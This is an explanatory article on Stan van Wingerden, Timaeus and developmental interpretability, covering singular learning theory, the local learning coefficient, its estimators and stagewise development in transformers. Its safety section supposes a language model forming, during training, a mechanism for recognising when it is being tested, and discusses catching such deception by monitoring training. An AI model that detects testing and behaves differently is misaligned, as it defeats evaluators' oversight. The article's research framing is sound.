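# Stan van Wingerden and Timaeus's developmental interpretability agenda

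## Who Stan van Wingerden is, and the theory behind Timaeus

Stan van Wingerden is a physicist by training and a co-founder of Timaeus, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Timaeus's main tool is singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Timaeus became known for developmental interpretability, which tries to understand a neural network's internal structure by following how that structure forms during training. Almost all of van Wingerden's papers and posts on these subjects are joint work, and the research agenda came from the mathematician Daniel Murfet.

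### From physics to Timaeus and Resolution

Van Wingerden has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and was chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm before he turned to AI safety. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the organisation in October 2023, after about four months of planning. Jesse Hoogland, another Amsterdam physics graduate, became executive director. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, took on strategy and outreach, and van Wingerden ran operations and finances. The founders wrote that they were contributing to an agenda that Daniel Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, had established. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to his profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, on the site of MATS, a research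 mentorship programme.

Timaeus began with four people and a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. A year later it put its size at around twenty people, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Van Wingerden's job had changed by 2025 to Director of Engineering, a title he still held in spring 2026. When Timaeus advertised for a research engineer in 2025, the advert said the new hire would report to him. The engineers built the software that ran the experiments, and their job included scaling those experiments to models with roughly 100 billion parameters.

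In June 2026 van Wingerden joined the founding team of Resolution, a larger alignment nonprofit formed by people from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Murfet, Hoogland and Marco Cozzi also came from Timaeus. Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from the institute. Resolution's research directors report to Irving. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It launched under the name Sequent. Two weeks later Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it was changing its name because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent.

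Resolution soon received a grant from a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

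Timaeus's leadership and at least some of its researchers moved to Resolution. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists Timaeus as one of Resolution's two origins. It is less clear whether Timaeus still exists as a separate organisation. *Resolution*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify, says Timaeus was renamed Resolution in October 2026, but this is weak evidence because the profile also gives the wrong month for Resolution's launch. Resolution's launch post names van Wingerden as a founder but doesn't give his job title.

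### Networks and their loss landscapes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Most of the networks relevant here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

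Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores each earlier token and the current one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a blend of information from those tokens, in those proportions, to the current token's list. In the sentence "The cat that chased the dogs was asleep", a head working at "dogs" might carry over from "cat" the information that the subject is singular, which makes "was" a better guess than "were". A layer usually contains several heads, each with its own weights, so different heads can end up doing different jobs. Van Wingerden is a joint first author of the 2024 paper about how that happens.

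Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 0.50 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 61%. Every possible setting of the weights has a loss. If a network had only two weights, one could plot each setting as a point on a map and the loss as the height above it. The resulting surface is the loss landscape, and its valleys are where the network does well. A real network has millions or billions of weights, so nobody can draw its landscape, but distance, volume and slope are still well defined.

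Classical statistics mostly assumes that the landscape has one lowest point and rises from it in every direction, like a bowl. Statisticians call such a model regular. The standard example is fitting a straight line to scattered points, where one slope and one intercept fit best and changing either makes the fit worse. Neural networks are not regular. Suppose the weight leading out of some unit is zero. The unit then has no effect on the output, so the weights leading into it can take any values without changing the loss. In that case, the best settings form a flat sheet.

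*Degeneracy* is the extent to which one can change the weights near a given point without changing the loss. Models that are not regular are called (strictly) singular, which gives singular learning theory (SLT) its name. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) classifies most modern architectures, including layered neural networks, as singular and concludes that the convenient results of classical theory do not hold for them. SLT is an attempt to find the results that do.

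### The local learning coefficient

SLT measures the degree of degeneracy with the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), usually written λ. Around a setting of the weights w* at the bottom of a valley, the nearby settings whose loss is within a small threshold ε of the loss at w* fill some volume in the space of weights. This volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC describes how fast. Once ε is small, each halving of ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. Equivalently, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

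In one dimension, let the loss be w², with its minimum at w = 0. The settings with a loss below ε are those between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. At a threshold of 0.01 the interval has length 0.20, and at 0.005 it has length 0.141. Halving the threshold divides the length by √2, or 2^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.

If the loss is instead w⁴, which is much flatter around zero, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), or 0.632 at a threshold of 0.01 and 0.532 at 0.005. Halving the threshold shrinks the length by a factor of only 2^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Both valleys have a single best point and no direction along which the loss is exactly constant, so counting flat directions would not distinguish them. Their LLCs differ because the LLC depends on how slowly the loss rises as well as whether it rises at all.

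In a regular model with d weights, the loss forms a bowl around its minimum. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose radius is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and the LLC is d/2. The LLC of a singular model can be far lower. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the toy loss a²b². This can be thought of as the loss of a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the correct output is always zero. The network's output is correct whenever either weight is zero, so its best settings form two crossing lines. Its LLC is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two weights would have an LLC of 1.

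Around the crossing point, the volume is proportional to √ε multiplied by the logarithm of 1/ε, so it is somewhat larger than √ε alone would give. A second number, the multiplicity, is one more than the power of the logarithm, so for this loss it is 2. In practice, the multiplicity matters much less than λ.

Low-loss regions in real models can have far more complicated shapes. Watanabe handles them with a theorem of algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, which guarantees that a suitable change of coordinates turns the loss near any point into a product of powers like a²b². One can then calculate λ from the exponents and from how the change of coordinates stretches volume. Irving gives this theorem as one of two sources for Resolution's name.

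Researchers treat the LLC as a measure of complexity because it reflects how precisely one must specify a working set of weights. The smaller the low-loss region, the more precise the description has to be. Each halving of the permitted error adds about λ bits to the description, where λ is the LLC, so a solution with an LLC of 10 needs about ten more bits each time and one with an LLC of 40 needs about forty. A lower LLC therefore means more degeneracy and a solution that is simpler in this sense, though not necessarily simpler for a person to explain.

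The LLC is *local* because it belongs to one point in the loss landscape, whereas Watanabe's learning coefficient belongs to a model and the data it has to describe. The LLC can therefore differ between two solutions in the same network, or between two moments in the network's training. Nobody can compute the volumes directly for a sizable network, so Timaeus estimates the LLC by sampling weights near the point of interest.

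### Watanabe's free energy formula

The LLC matters in the theory because of a result about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights rather than choosing one. It starts with a distribution called the prior and, as data come in, shifts probability towards the settings that predicted them well. The updated distribution is called the posterior. After n samples, the posterior probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is its average loss on those samples.

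To see how much probability a whole region of the landscape has, one adds up this quantity over the region. A region can therefore do well in two ways, by containing settings with a very low loss or by containing a very large number of decent ones. The *free energy* of a region, a term from physics, is minus the logarithm of the sum. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Watanabe's formula gives its leading terms when n is large:

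F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the best point in the region, λ is the LLC there, and the logarithm is the natural one.

The second term follows from the volume picture. A setting whose loss exceeds the best by 1/n has e^(−1), about 37%, of the best setting's weight in the sum, and one whose loss exceeds it by 10/n has less than a hundredth of one percent. So the settings that count are roughly those whose loss is within 1/n of the best. By the definition of the LLC, their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying that by e^(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives nL + λ log n. A careful proof takes much more work and needs some technical conditions. *Math for AI safety* lists a smoothness requirement (the functions must be real-analytic) and a mild bound on variance. Networks with the popular ReLU unit do not strictly meet the smoothness requirement, because ReLU has a kink.

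For a regular model, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. That criterion gives every solution in the same network the same penalty, because they all have the same number of weights, so it always favors the solution with the lowest loss. With the LLC in place of d/2, the penalty varies between solutions, so the formula can favor a solution with higher loss for a while if it is simple enough.

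For example, suppose a network has two solutions, each in its own region of the landscape. Solution A is crude, with a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10. Solution B predicts better, with a loss of 0.45, but needs much finer tuning and has an LLC of 40. The free energies are 0.50n + 10 log n for A and 0.45n + 40 log n for B.

| Samples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More posterior probability |
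|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 726 | A |
| 5,125 | 2,648 | 2,648 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,868 | B |

B's advantage over A grows by 0.05 with every sample, while its extra penalty of 30 log n grows more and more slowly. The two balance when 0.05n = 30 log n, at about 5,125 samples. The posterior favours A before that point and B after it.

The changeover is abrupt, because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. A is about 80 times as probable as B at 5,025 samples, but by 5,225 samples B is about 80 times as probable as A. This move of the posterior from one region to another as the number of samples grows is a *Bayesian phase transition*. It occurs only if the solution with the lower loss is also the more complex one, because if B had both the lower loss and the lower LLC, the formula would favor it at every sample size.

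The exact figure of 5,125 is unreliable, even for an invented case, because the formula leaves out terms that grow very slowly or not at all with n, including the effect of the prior. If the omitted terms gave A an extra advantage of 10, the switch would come a little over 200 samples later, but the order of events would be the same.

### From Bayesian inference to ordinary training

These results are about Bayesian inference, and nobody trains large networks that way. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant. The weights start at random values, and each step makes the small change that would reduce the loss fastest, as estimated from a small batch of data. Training therefore has only one setting of the weights at a time, and can move only to settings reachable from the current one. A Bayesian posterior covers all possible settings at once and can concentrate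 in a region that no training run would find. Also, the n in Watanabe's formula is the number of data samples, not the number of training steps.

So the worked example does not predict that a network in training will sit at A and then jump to B after some number of steps. Such jumps do seem to occur, though. Researchers sometimes see the loss stay level for a time, drop fairly quickly and level off again. In the discussion under the announcement of Timaeus, a member of the research group called this a dynamical phase transition, in which the weights are influenced for a while by one critical point of the loss (a place where the landscape is level) and then by another. The member conceded that the link between dynamical and Bayesian transitions is not obvious, but argued that critical points of the loss also dominate the Bayesian phases, so one can estimate the LLC on either side of a jump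 in training and ask whether a Bayesian transition could underlie it.

Three years later, the theoretical gap remained. *Math for AI safety*, from September 2026, calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry of SLT also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Timaeus's researchers have acknowledged relying on a positive answer. Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) proposes a way to steer what a network learns by changing its training data. It says in a footnote that part of its reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favours.

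*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a more modest proposal for using the theory, which is to take the weights a training run has reached, treat the neighbourhood around them as one region of a Bayesian model, and apply SLT's measurements there. The proposal assumes only that the local geometry carries useful information about what the network has learned so far, which experiments can test. It doesn't predict which region SGD will go to next.

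## The 2023 agenda and its case for safety

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, 2023) set out the research agenda in July 2023, three months before Timaeus launched. The post, on the forum LessWrong, came out of the first conference on SLT and AI alignment. It proposed following a network's development one phase transition at a time.

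Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start from a trained network and try to work out which features it represents and which circuits compute them. Hoogland and colleagues compared their approach to developmental biology, which explains a body by following its growth from the embryo. They credited Naomi Saphra with an earlier proposal to study networks partway through training. When a commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, raised a related proposal, Hoogland replied that the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them.

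### Why phase transitions

The authors gave three reasons for this emphasis. One was that phase transitions exist. Their two main examples were a toy model by Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. These are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the same text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a fairly short period of training, when the model also gets much better at using earlier text.

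They also argued that phase transitions are easy to find, because in physics some measurable quantities diverge at a transition while large-scale order appears. Finally, they thought transitions might be universal, meaning that different networks develop the same structures. If so, what researchers learn from one network will apply to others, just as biologists can generalize from one mouse to another because mice have the same organs arranged in the same way.

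The second and third reasons rely on the physics of second-order transitions, such as iron losing its magnetism when heated. Very different materials follow the same laws near such transitions. But the transitions in SLT are first-order, like water boiling, as a member of the research group pointed out that October in the discussion under the launch announcement by van Wingerden and colleagues. A first-order transition can still be easy to spot, because some quantities jump. The physical argument for universality carries over less easily, so universality in networks needs its own evidence. In the announcement, van Wingerden and colleagues were more cautious about detection, warning that transitions might not show up on "naive probes".

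Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that enough of what a network learns emerges in phase transitions to make transitions a good way of organising the subject. They did not think that all of it emerges this way.

### Are the jumps in training Bayesian transitions?

The agenda's central conjecture is that most of the sudden changes researchers see during training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. The agenda acknowledges an obvious difficulty, which is that a training run follows one setting of the weights, like a single particle, and physics has no phase transitions for a single particle. Its argument for expecting a connection anyway is that the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both the path of SGD and the phases of the Bayesian posterior.

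The main early evidence came from a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model small enough to analyse by hand. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. Only one of the six numbers is nonzero in each data sample. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and each output has one bias, so the network has 18 parameters.

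Murfet co-wrote the paper, but van Wingerden was not an author. The paper proves that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input. In the hexagon, each of the six inputs has its own corner. In a variant of the pentagon, the network always outputs the average value for the sixth input.

| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
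|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with an average guess | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each LLC here is half the number of directions in which changing the weights raises the loss. At the hexagon, the only change that leaves the loss the same is rotating all the arrows together, so the loss rises in 17 of the 18 directions and the LLC is 17/2, or 8.5. At the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. That removes three more directions from the count, so the LLC is 14/2, or 7.

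The hexagon is more accurate but more complex than the pentagon, so the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch to it once there are enough data, at about 600 samples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence for the theory of Bayesian learning, at least in this network. Their method for classifying the arrangements became unreliable below about 400 samples.

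They then trained the same network with SGD, starting many runs near a four-cornered arrangement to make transitions easier to see. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the critical points they had already classified, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. Some runs went from a four-cornered arrangement to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with an average guess.

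No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that was the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggested that such a jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. The runs that moved to the average guess are also hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. The hexagon has the same LLC as the average guess and a lower loss, so by the main terms of the formula it should have the higher posterior probability at every sample size.

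Chen and colleagues therefore wrote that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. They proposed a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, under which every dynamical transition in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two regions. The two regions only need to swap order in posterior probability at some sample size, and neither has to rank first overall. Since a drop in training already lowers the loss, the main remaining condition, with enough samples, is that the LLC goes up. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

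That test is fairly easy to pass. Older work on linear networks, which Chen and colleagues discuss, also finds that training tends to move from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. A rising LLC is consistent with the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian transition explains the jump or predicts when it will happen.

One commenter on the Timaeus announcement doubted that anyone had established that phase transitions occur outside toy models. The commenter wrote that larger networks often have S-shaped loss curves, but that these have a more ordinary explanation. A capability may need two components, each useless without the other. While both are weak, strengthening either one barely reduces the loss, so learning is slow. Progress speeds up as they improve together and levels off once they work. The commenter thought this probably happens with induction heads.

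The member of the research group who replied agreed that two-component cases are dynamical transitions. Whether a Bayesian transition underlies one is a separate question, which an LLC comparison like that of Chen and colleagues could help to answer. The member conceded that Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models were "not established yet", but was reasonably confident that they exist. This reply answers the question about definitions better than it answers the doubt, because the two-component and Bayesian explanations can both be true of the same jump. A higher LLC afterwards would therefore not rule out the simpler two-component explanation.

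In an otherwise admiring review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy listed the missing link between SLT and SGD as one of the main reservations. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so SLT needs to be extended to SGD or another algorithm that a computer can run. Kosoy suggested looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long a sampling algorithm takes to approach the posterior. Kosoy also asked what makes neural networks special among singular models, since SLT applies to many models that nobody would use for language.

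Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, made some progress on the first of these problems by studying gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, in the limit of very small steps. For the toy loss a⁴b², which is zero along two crossing lines, the LLC is 1/2 along most of the line b = 0 and 1/4 along the line a = 0. Larsson predicts, from a heuristic argument, that noise alone will make a run starting on the first line wander until it meets the second, where the solutions are more degenerate, and that the run will then stay on the second line.

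Larsson derived the expected motion for a general class of smooth losses but did not prove that the algorithm converges to it. The result also describes movement between equally good solutions towards a lower LLC, whereas the agenda concerns transitions like those in Chen and colleagues' network, which lower the loss and raise the LLC.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, to a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge. The networks agree with the theory, but the training procedure filters out runs that got stuck at poor solutions. Getting stuck is also the likely reason SGD never found the hexagon. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the relation between the Bayesian theory and stages in SGD training as conjectural.

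### The safety argument

The case for safety doesn't depend entirely on that conjecture. Hoogland and colleagues began with the lesson from program verification that checking a system's inputs and outputs is generally not enough to ensure it does what one thinks it does. Many alignment proposals therefore rely on looking inside the model, for example to detect deception. Hoogland and colleagues hoped to reduce the work this takes by telling people when and where to look.

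If a language model began, partway through training, to form a mechanism for recognising when people are testing it, researchers would first have to detect that the model's structure was changing. This assumes that the mechanism forms in a reasonably distinct step and that some practical measurement picks it up. They would then locate the change in a subset of the weights, which assumes that it is confined to one. Next they would work out how the mechanism fits with existing structures, such as which parts supply its information and which use its output. This would require them to already understand much of the network.

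Evaluators could then take a copy of the model from the right moment and test the right part of it. This assumes they have tests that can tell a dangerous mechanism from a harmless one. A jump in the LLC can't do this, because it shows only that the model has become more complex. Ideally, developers would prevent the dangerous mechanism from forming or abort the run. To abort, they would have to be willing to give up an expensive run, while prevention would require an early enough warning and a known way to change what the model learns. The agenda did not supply such a method, though Timaeus later looked for one in the choice of training data.

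The earlier steps would be useful even if prevention were impossible, since evaluators can't examine every part of a model at every moment. But each step is harder than the one before, and the strongest claims for safety depend on the last.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that the case for the agenda was stronger than presented. Between transitions, a model changes slowly, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond. At a transition, "extrapolation fails rapidly". Phase transitions would then matter most for safety, even if a model learns most things gradually.

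Wentworth's argument depends on the transitions being fast, but some that Timaeus later found were not. In February 2024, Timaeus reported that the changes it had detected in small transformers were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", and began calling them developmental stages. A slow stage leaves time to react if somebody notices it. Some of these stages were hard to see in the loss, which suggests a different reason to measure the LLC. It may reveal changes that other measurements miss, whether or not they are sudden.

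Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could anticipate a transition. He worried that a network might assemble most of an algorithm before it has any visible effect, so a detector that responds only when performance improves would miss most of the process. Murfet replied that performance is a lagging indicator and that the learning coefficient seemed to register transitions earlier, for example in the toy model. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. He guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand the structure, without replaying its formation step by step. That would help more with interpretation than with prevention. Van Wingerden did not join the discussion under the agenda, where Murfet and Hoogland answered for the authors.

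### Four ways to fail, and a plan

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the agenda could fail. One is that transitions might be *too infrequent*. For example, induction heads might form in a transition while nearly everything else develops gradually. A monitor that detected every transition could then still miss a dangerous capability that grew gradually.

Transitions might instead be *too frequent*. If a model went through a small one for every fact it memorised, an alarm would sound almost constantly. A commenter on the Timaeus announcement also raised this worry. The respondent answered that transitions probably vary in scale and that researchers would find the large ones first, such as the start of in-context learning (using earlier text to improve later predictions). The small ones would not overwhelm researchers, because they are hard to detect. This is only reassuring if the dangerous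 changes are large. The respondent also admitted that there might be a wide gap in scale between the obvious transitions and the smaller ones, and that everything that matters for alignment might be among the smaller ones, which would take much more computing power or much better tools to detect.

A transition might be *too large*, as when learning one new skill reorganises most of the network and researchers have to interpret the whole model again. The authors thought there was substantial evidence against this. Li and colleagues had found in 2021 that networks can perform very well even when training is restricted to moving the weights in a few directions. But a single direction can involve every weight in the network, so this doesn't show that a change is confined to a small part of the model. Pruning, which removes many of a network's weights with little loss of performance, is closer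 to the evidence required to show that.

Finally, the structures might be *too isolated*. Researchers might learn when a model acquired a mechanism for matching brackets and another for repeating names, yet have no way to combine these findings into an account of the whole model. The agenda's most ambitious goal was to produce such an account, using the history of a network's transitions as a kind of transcript of the program it had learned.

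The plan began with six months of "sanity checks". The authors planned to finish analyzing the toy model, repeat the analysis for induction heads, and build a library of examples from areas such as vision and code. They would choose networks whose final structure was already known, look for transitions during training, and save copies of the weights around each one. They would then try to identify which weights mattered at each transition, examine the saved copies using mechanistic interpretability, and compare the results with the known final structure. In the next phase, they would develop measurements that reveal more about what forms in a transition.

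In its February 2024 update, Timaeus wrote that it was substantially more confident and now expected that enough important structure forms in discrete stages, though it did not predict that all structure does. The evidence came from toy models, linear networks and transformers with up to 3 million parameters, so it provided little information about whether dangerous capabilities in large models would form this way.

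Kosoy's review offers a way to hedge against that uncertainty. Kosoy thought generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, deserved the central place that the agenda gave to phase transitions. Alignment methods have to keep working in new situations, and researchers could use a theory of generalisation to work out under what conditions they will. Such a theory might also help them infer human values from human behaviour, if people learn in a similar way. SLT could contribute to all of this even if phase transitions turned out to be rare.

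### Capabilities risk

A theory that explains how networks learn could also help people build more powerful ones. Samin also asked about this, but Murfet's reply did not address it. Three months later, in the Timaeus announcement, van Wingerden and colleagues acknowledged that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability could speed up AI capabilities. They said they were seeking advice and promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk by the end of the research sprint then under way.

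They saw a similar risk in drawing more scientists into alignment, since some might end up advancing capabilities. They answered that scientists were already becoming interested as the dangers grew more visible, so the open questions were when these scientists would start to contribute and what they would work on.

Another commenter asked whether Timaeus would consider not publishing its results by default. Timaeus replied that it already did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that it judged its current projects to pose no significant risk of this kind. It gave no criteria for these decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell what sort of result it would have held back.

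## Measuring development, from whole models to single attention heads

To test the agenda's conjecture about phase transitions, researchers needed a way to measure the LLC repeatedly during a training run. They measured it first for whole models and then for single attention heads.

### Estimating the LLC

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimator that avoids computing the volumes that define the LLC. The method starts at the trained weights w*, takes many noisy steps that stay near w*, and averages how far the loss rises:

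λ̂(w*) = nβ × [average of L(w) over the steps − L(w*)]

Here L is the loss on n samples of data, and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. In a more degenerate valley, the steps reach low-loss points more easily, which makes the average rise, and therefore the estimate, smaller.

The steps must visit each setting w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours settings with low loss, and the second favours settings close to w*. If we ignore the second term, the formula works because the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than t is roughly proportional to t^λ. The excess loss at a visited setting then averages λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. The average excess is 1/(2nβ) for a loss of w² and 1/(4nβ) for a loss of w⁴, which gives LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4, the same values as the volume calculation.

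Timaeus produces the steps with *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. In this version, each step also includes a pull back towards w*:

new w = w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance ε

The slope ∇L comes from a small batch of data, as in ordinary training. Researchers usually run several independent sequences of steps, called chains, and average over them.

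| Setting | What it controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | How strongly low loss attracts the sampler | If it is too high, the steps become unstable unless ε shrinks |
| γ | How strongly the sampler returns to w* | If it is too low, the sampler escapes to a better solution |
| ε | The size of each step | If it is too small, the estimate doesn't settle in time |
| Chains and draws | How many settings enter the average | If there are too few, the estimate is noisy |

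The LLC estimate depends on these settings, although the true LLC doesn't. For the one-weight loss w², with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the values Timaeus later used for attention heads, the pull keeps the sampler so close to the minimum that the estimate is about 0.12 instead of 0.5. For the steeper valley 100w², whose LLC is also 0.5, the estimate is 0.48. A strong pull therefore makes the estimate depend on the valley's steepness, which doesn't affect the true LLC.

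*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) introduced the estimator to alignment researchers in October 2023. Hoogland and van Wingerden mainly criticized the common practice of judging a solution's simplicity by the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. They compared the losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴. Both have zero curvature at the origin, so their Hessians there are identical, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

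They cared more about ranking solutions correctly by LLC than about estimating the exact values. They had not yet confirmed that the estimator ranks them correctly, and warned users to expect some negative and even infinite estimates. The one-weight example shows how the ranking can fail. With the same settings, a steep enough w⁴ valley gets an estimate close to 0.25, higher than the 0.12 for w², although w⁴ has the lower true LLC.

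Researchers can check the estimator in deep linear networks, whose layers have no nonlinear units, because the true LLC is known for these networks but not for transformers. Timaeus reported in February 2024 that the estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

Van Wingerden also helped turn the method into software. The 2024 citation for Timaeus's Python library, *DevInterp* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), lists him first among its four main contributors but doesn't specify who wrote which part. Version 1.2.0 came with a warning that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a science". *DevInterp* 2.0 (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) is a rewrite by ten authors, with van Wingerden listed last. It can restrict the measurement to single attention heads in more than 85 types of model, but the results remain sensitive to the settings.

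### Stages in whole models

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the estimator to follow two small transformers through training. Van Wingerden is not among the six authors. Murfet came up with the idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages.

One transformer was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. It had no MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately and hold much of an ordinary transformer's weights. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at copies of the weights saved during training, smoothed the curve, and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The plateaus mark the boundaries between *developmental stages*. The positions of these boundaries depend on choices such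 as the amount of smoothing, but after making those choices, researchers can find the stages automatically.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, using information about position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
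| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–about 50,000 | No significant change found |

Separate tests provided the evidence for what happened in each stage. At the end of LM1, for example, the model's predictions were about as close to the bigram frequencies in the training data as they ever got. During LM2, erasing the model's information about position started to hurt its predictions.

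During LM3 and LM4, the model forms two halves of one mechanism. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" carries the information that it came after "Ada". At the next "Ada", an induction head can find the token marked with "Ada" and predict "Lovelace".

The researchers knew what the model was learning in LM3 but could not explain why its LLC fell. In a comment under *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a member of the research group noted that the loss hardly changes in this stage and asked, "How is the model simplifying?" The fall does not fit the type of transition the agenda emphasised, in which a model becomes more accurate but also more complex. Hoogland and colleagues called a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem.

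LM5 takes up about two-thirds of training. The LLC estimates are noisy there, and in three of five training runs the plateaus split the stage further. The authors drew no conclusions from these subdivisions.

One finding bears on Samin's worry that a network could assemble most of a mechanism before the mechanism has any visible effect. The researchers compared the attention heads' weights directly and found that the heads that would later make up the induction mechanism began to connect during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. They could not have learned from the LLC curve alone that an induction mechanism was forming.

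The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters. Each input was a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output from the examples. It first learned to ignore the examples and guess zero, the best answer without them, and then learned to use them. In the next two stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while its LLC fell. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero over the same period, so changes to many other weights stopped affecting the output. The researchers conjectured that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. Hessian-based measures missed three of the four stage boundaries.

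These results show that changes in the LLC often coincide with changes in what a model has learned, but not that one causes the other. The authors left a causal connection to future work. The study first appeared in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. A 2025 version used "drives" in its title to link degeneracy to development, but the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), uses "and", which describes the evidence better.

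### The refined LLC

An LLC for the whole model can show that something changed, but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (October 2024) addressed this by measuring one part of a model at a time. George Wang, Hoogland and van Wingerden contributed equally, and Zach Furman and Murfet were the other authors. It was a spotlight paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

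The *weight-refined LLC* measures degeneracy in the weights of one component, such as an attention head, while all other weights stay frozen. The *data-refined LLC* lets all the weights vary but calculates the loss on a different kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two. The definition otherwise matches that of the ordinary LLC. In practice, the sampler changes only the chosen weights and draws its batches from the chosen data.

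The weight-refined LLC of a head measures roughly how much information its weights need to contain for the rest of the network to work as well as it does. A head with no effect on the loss would have an LLC of zero.

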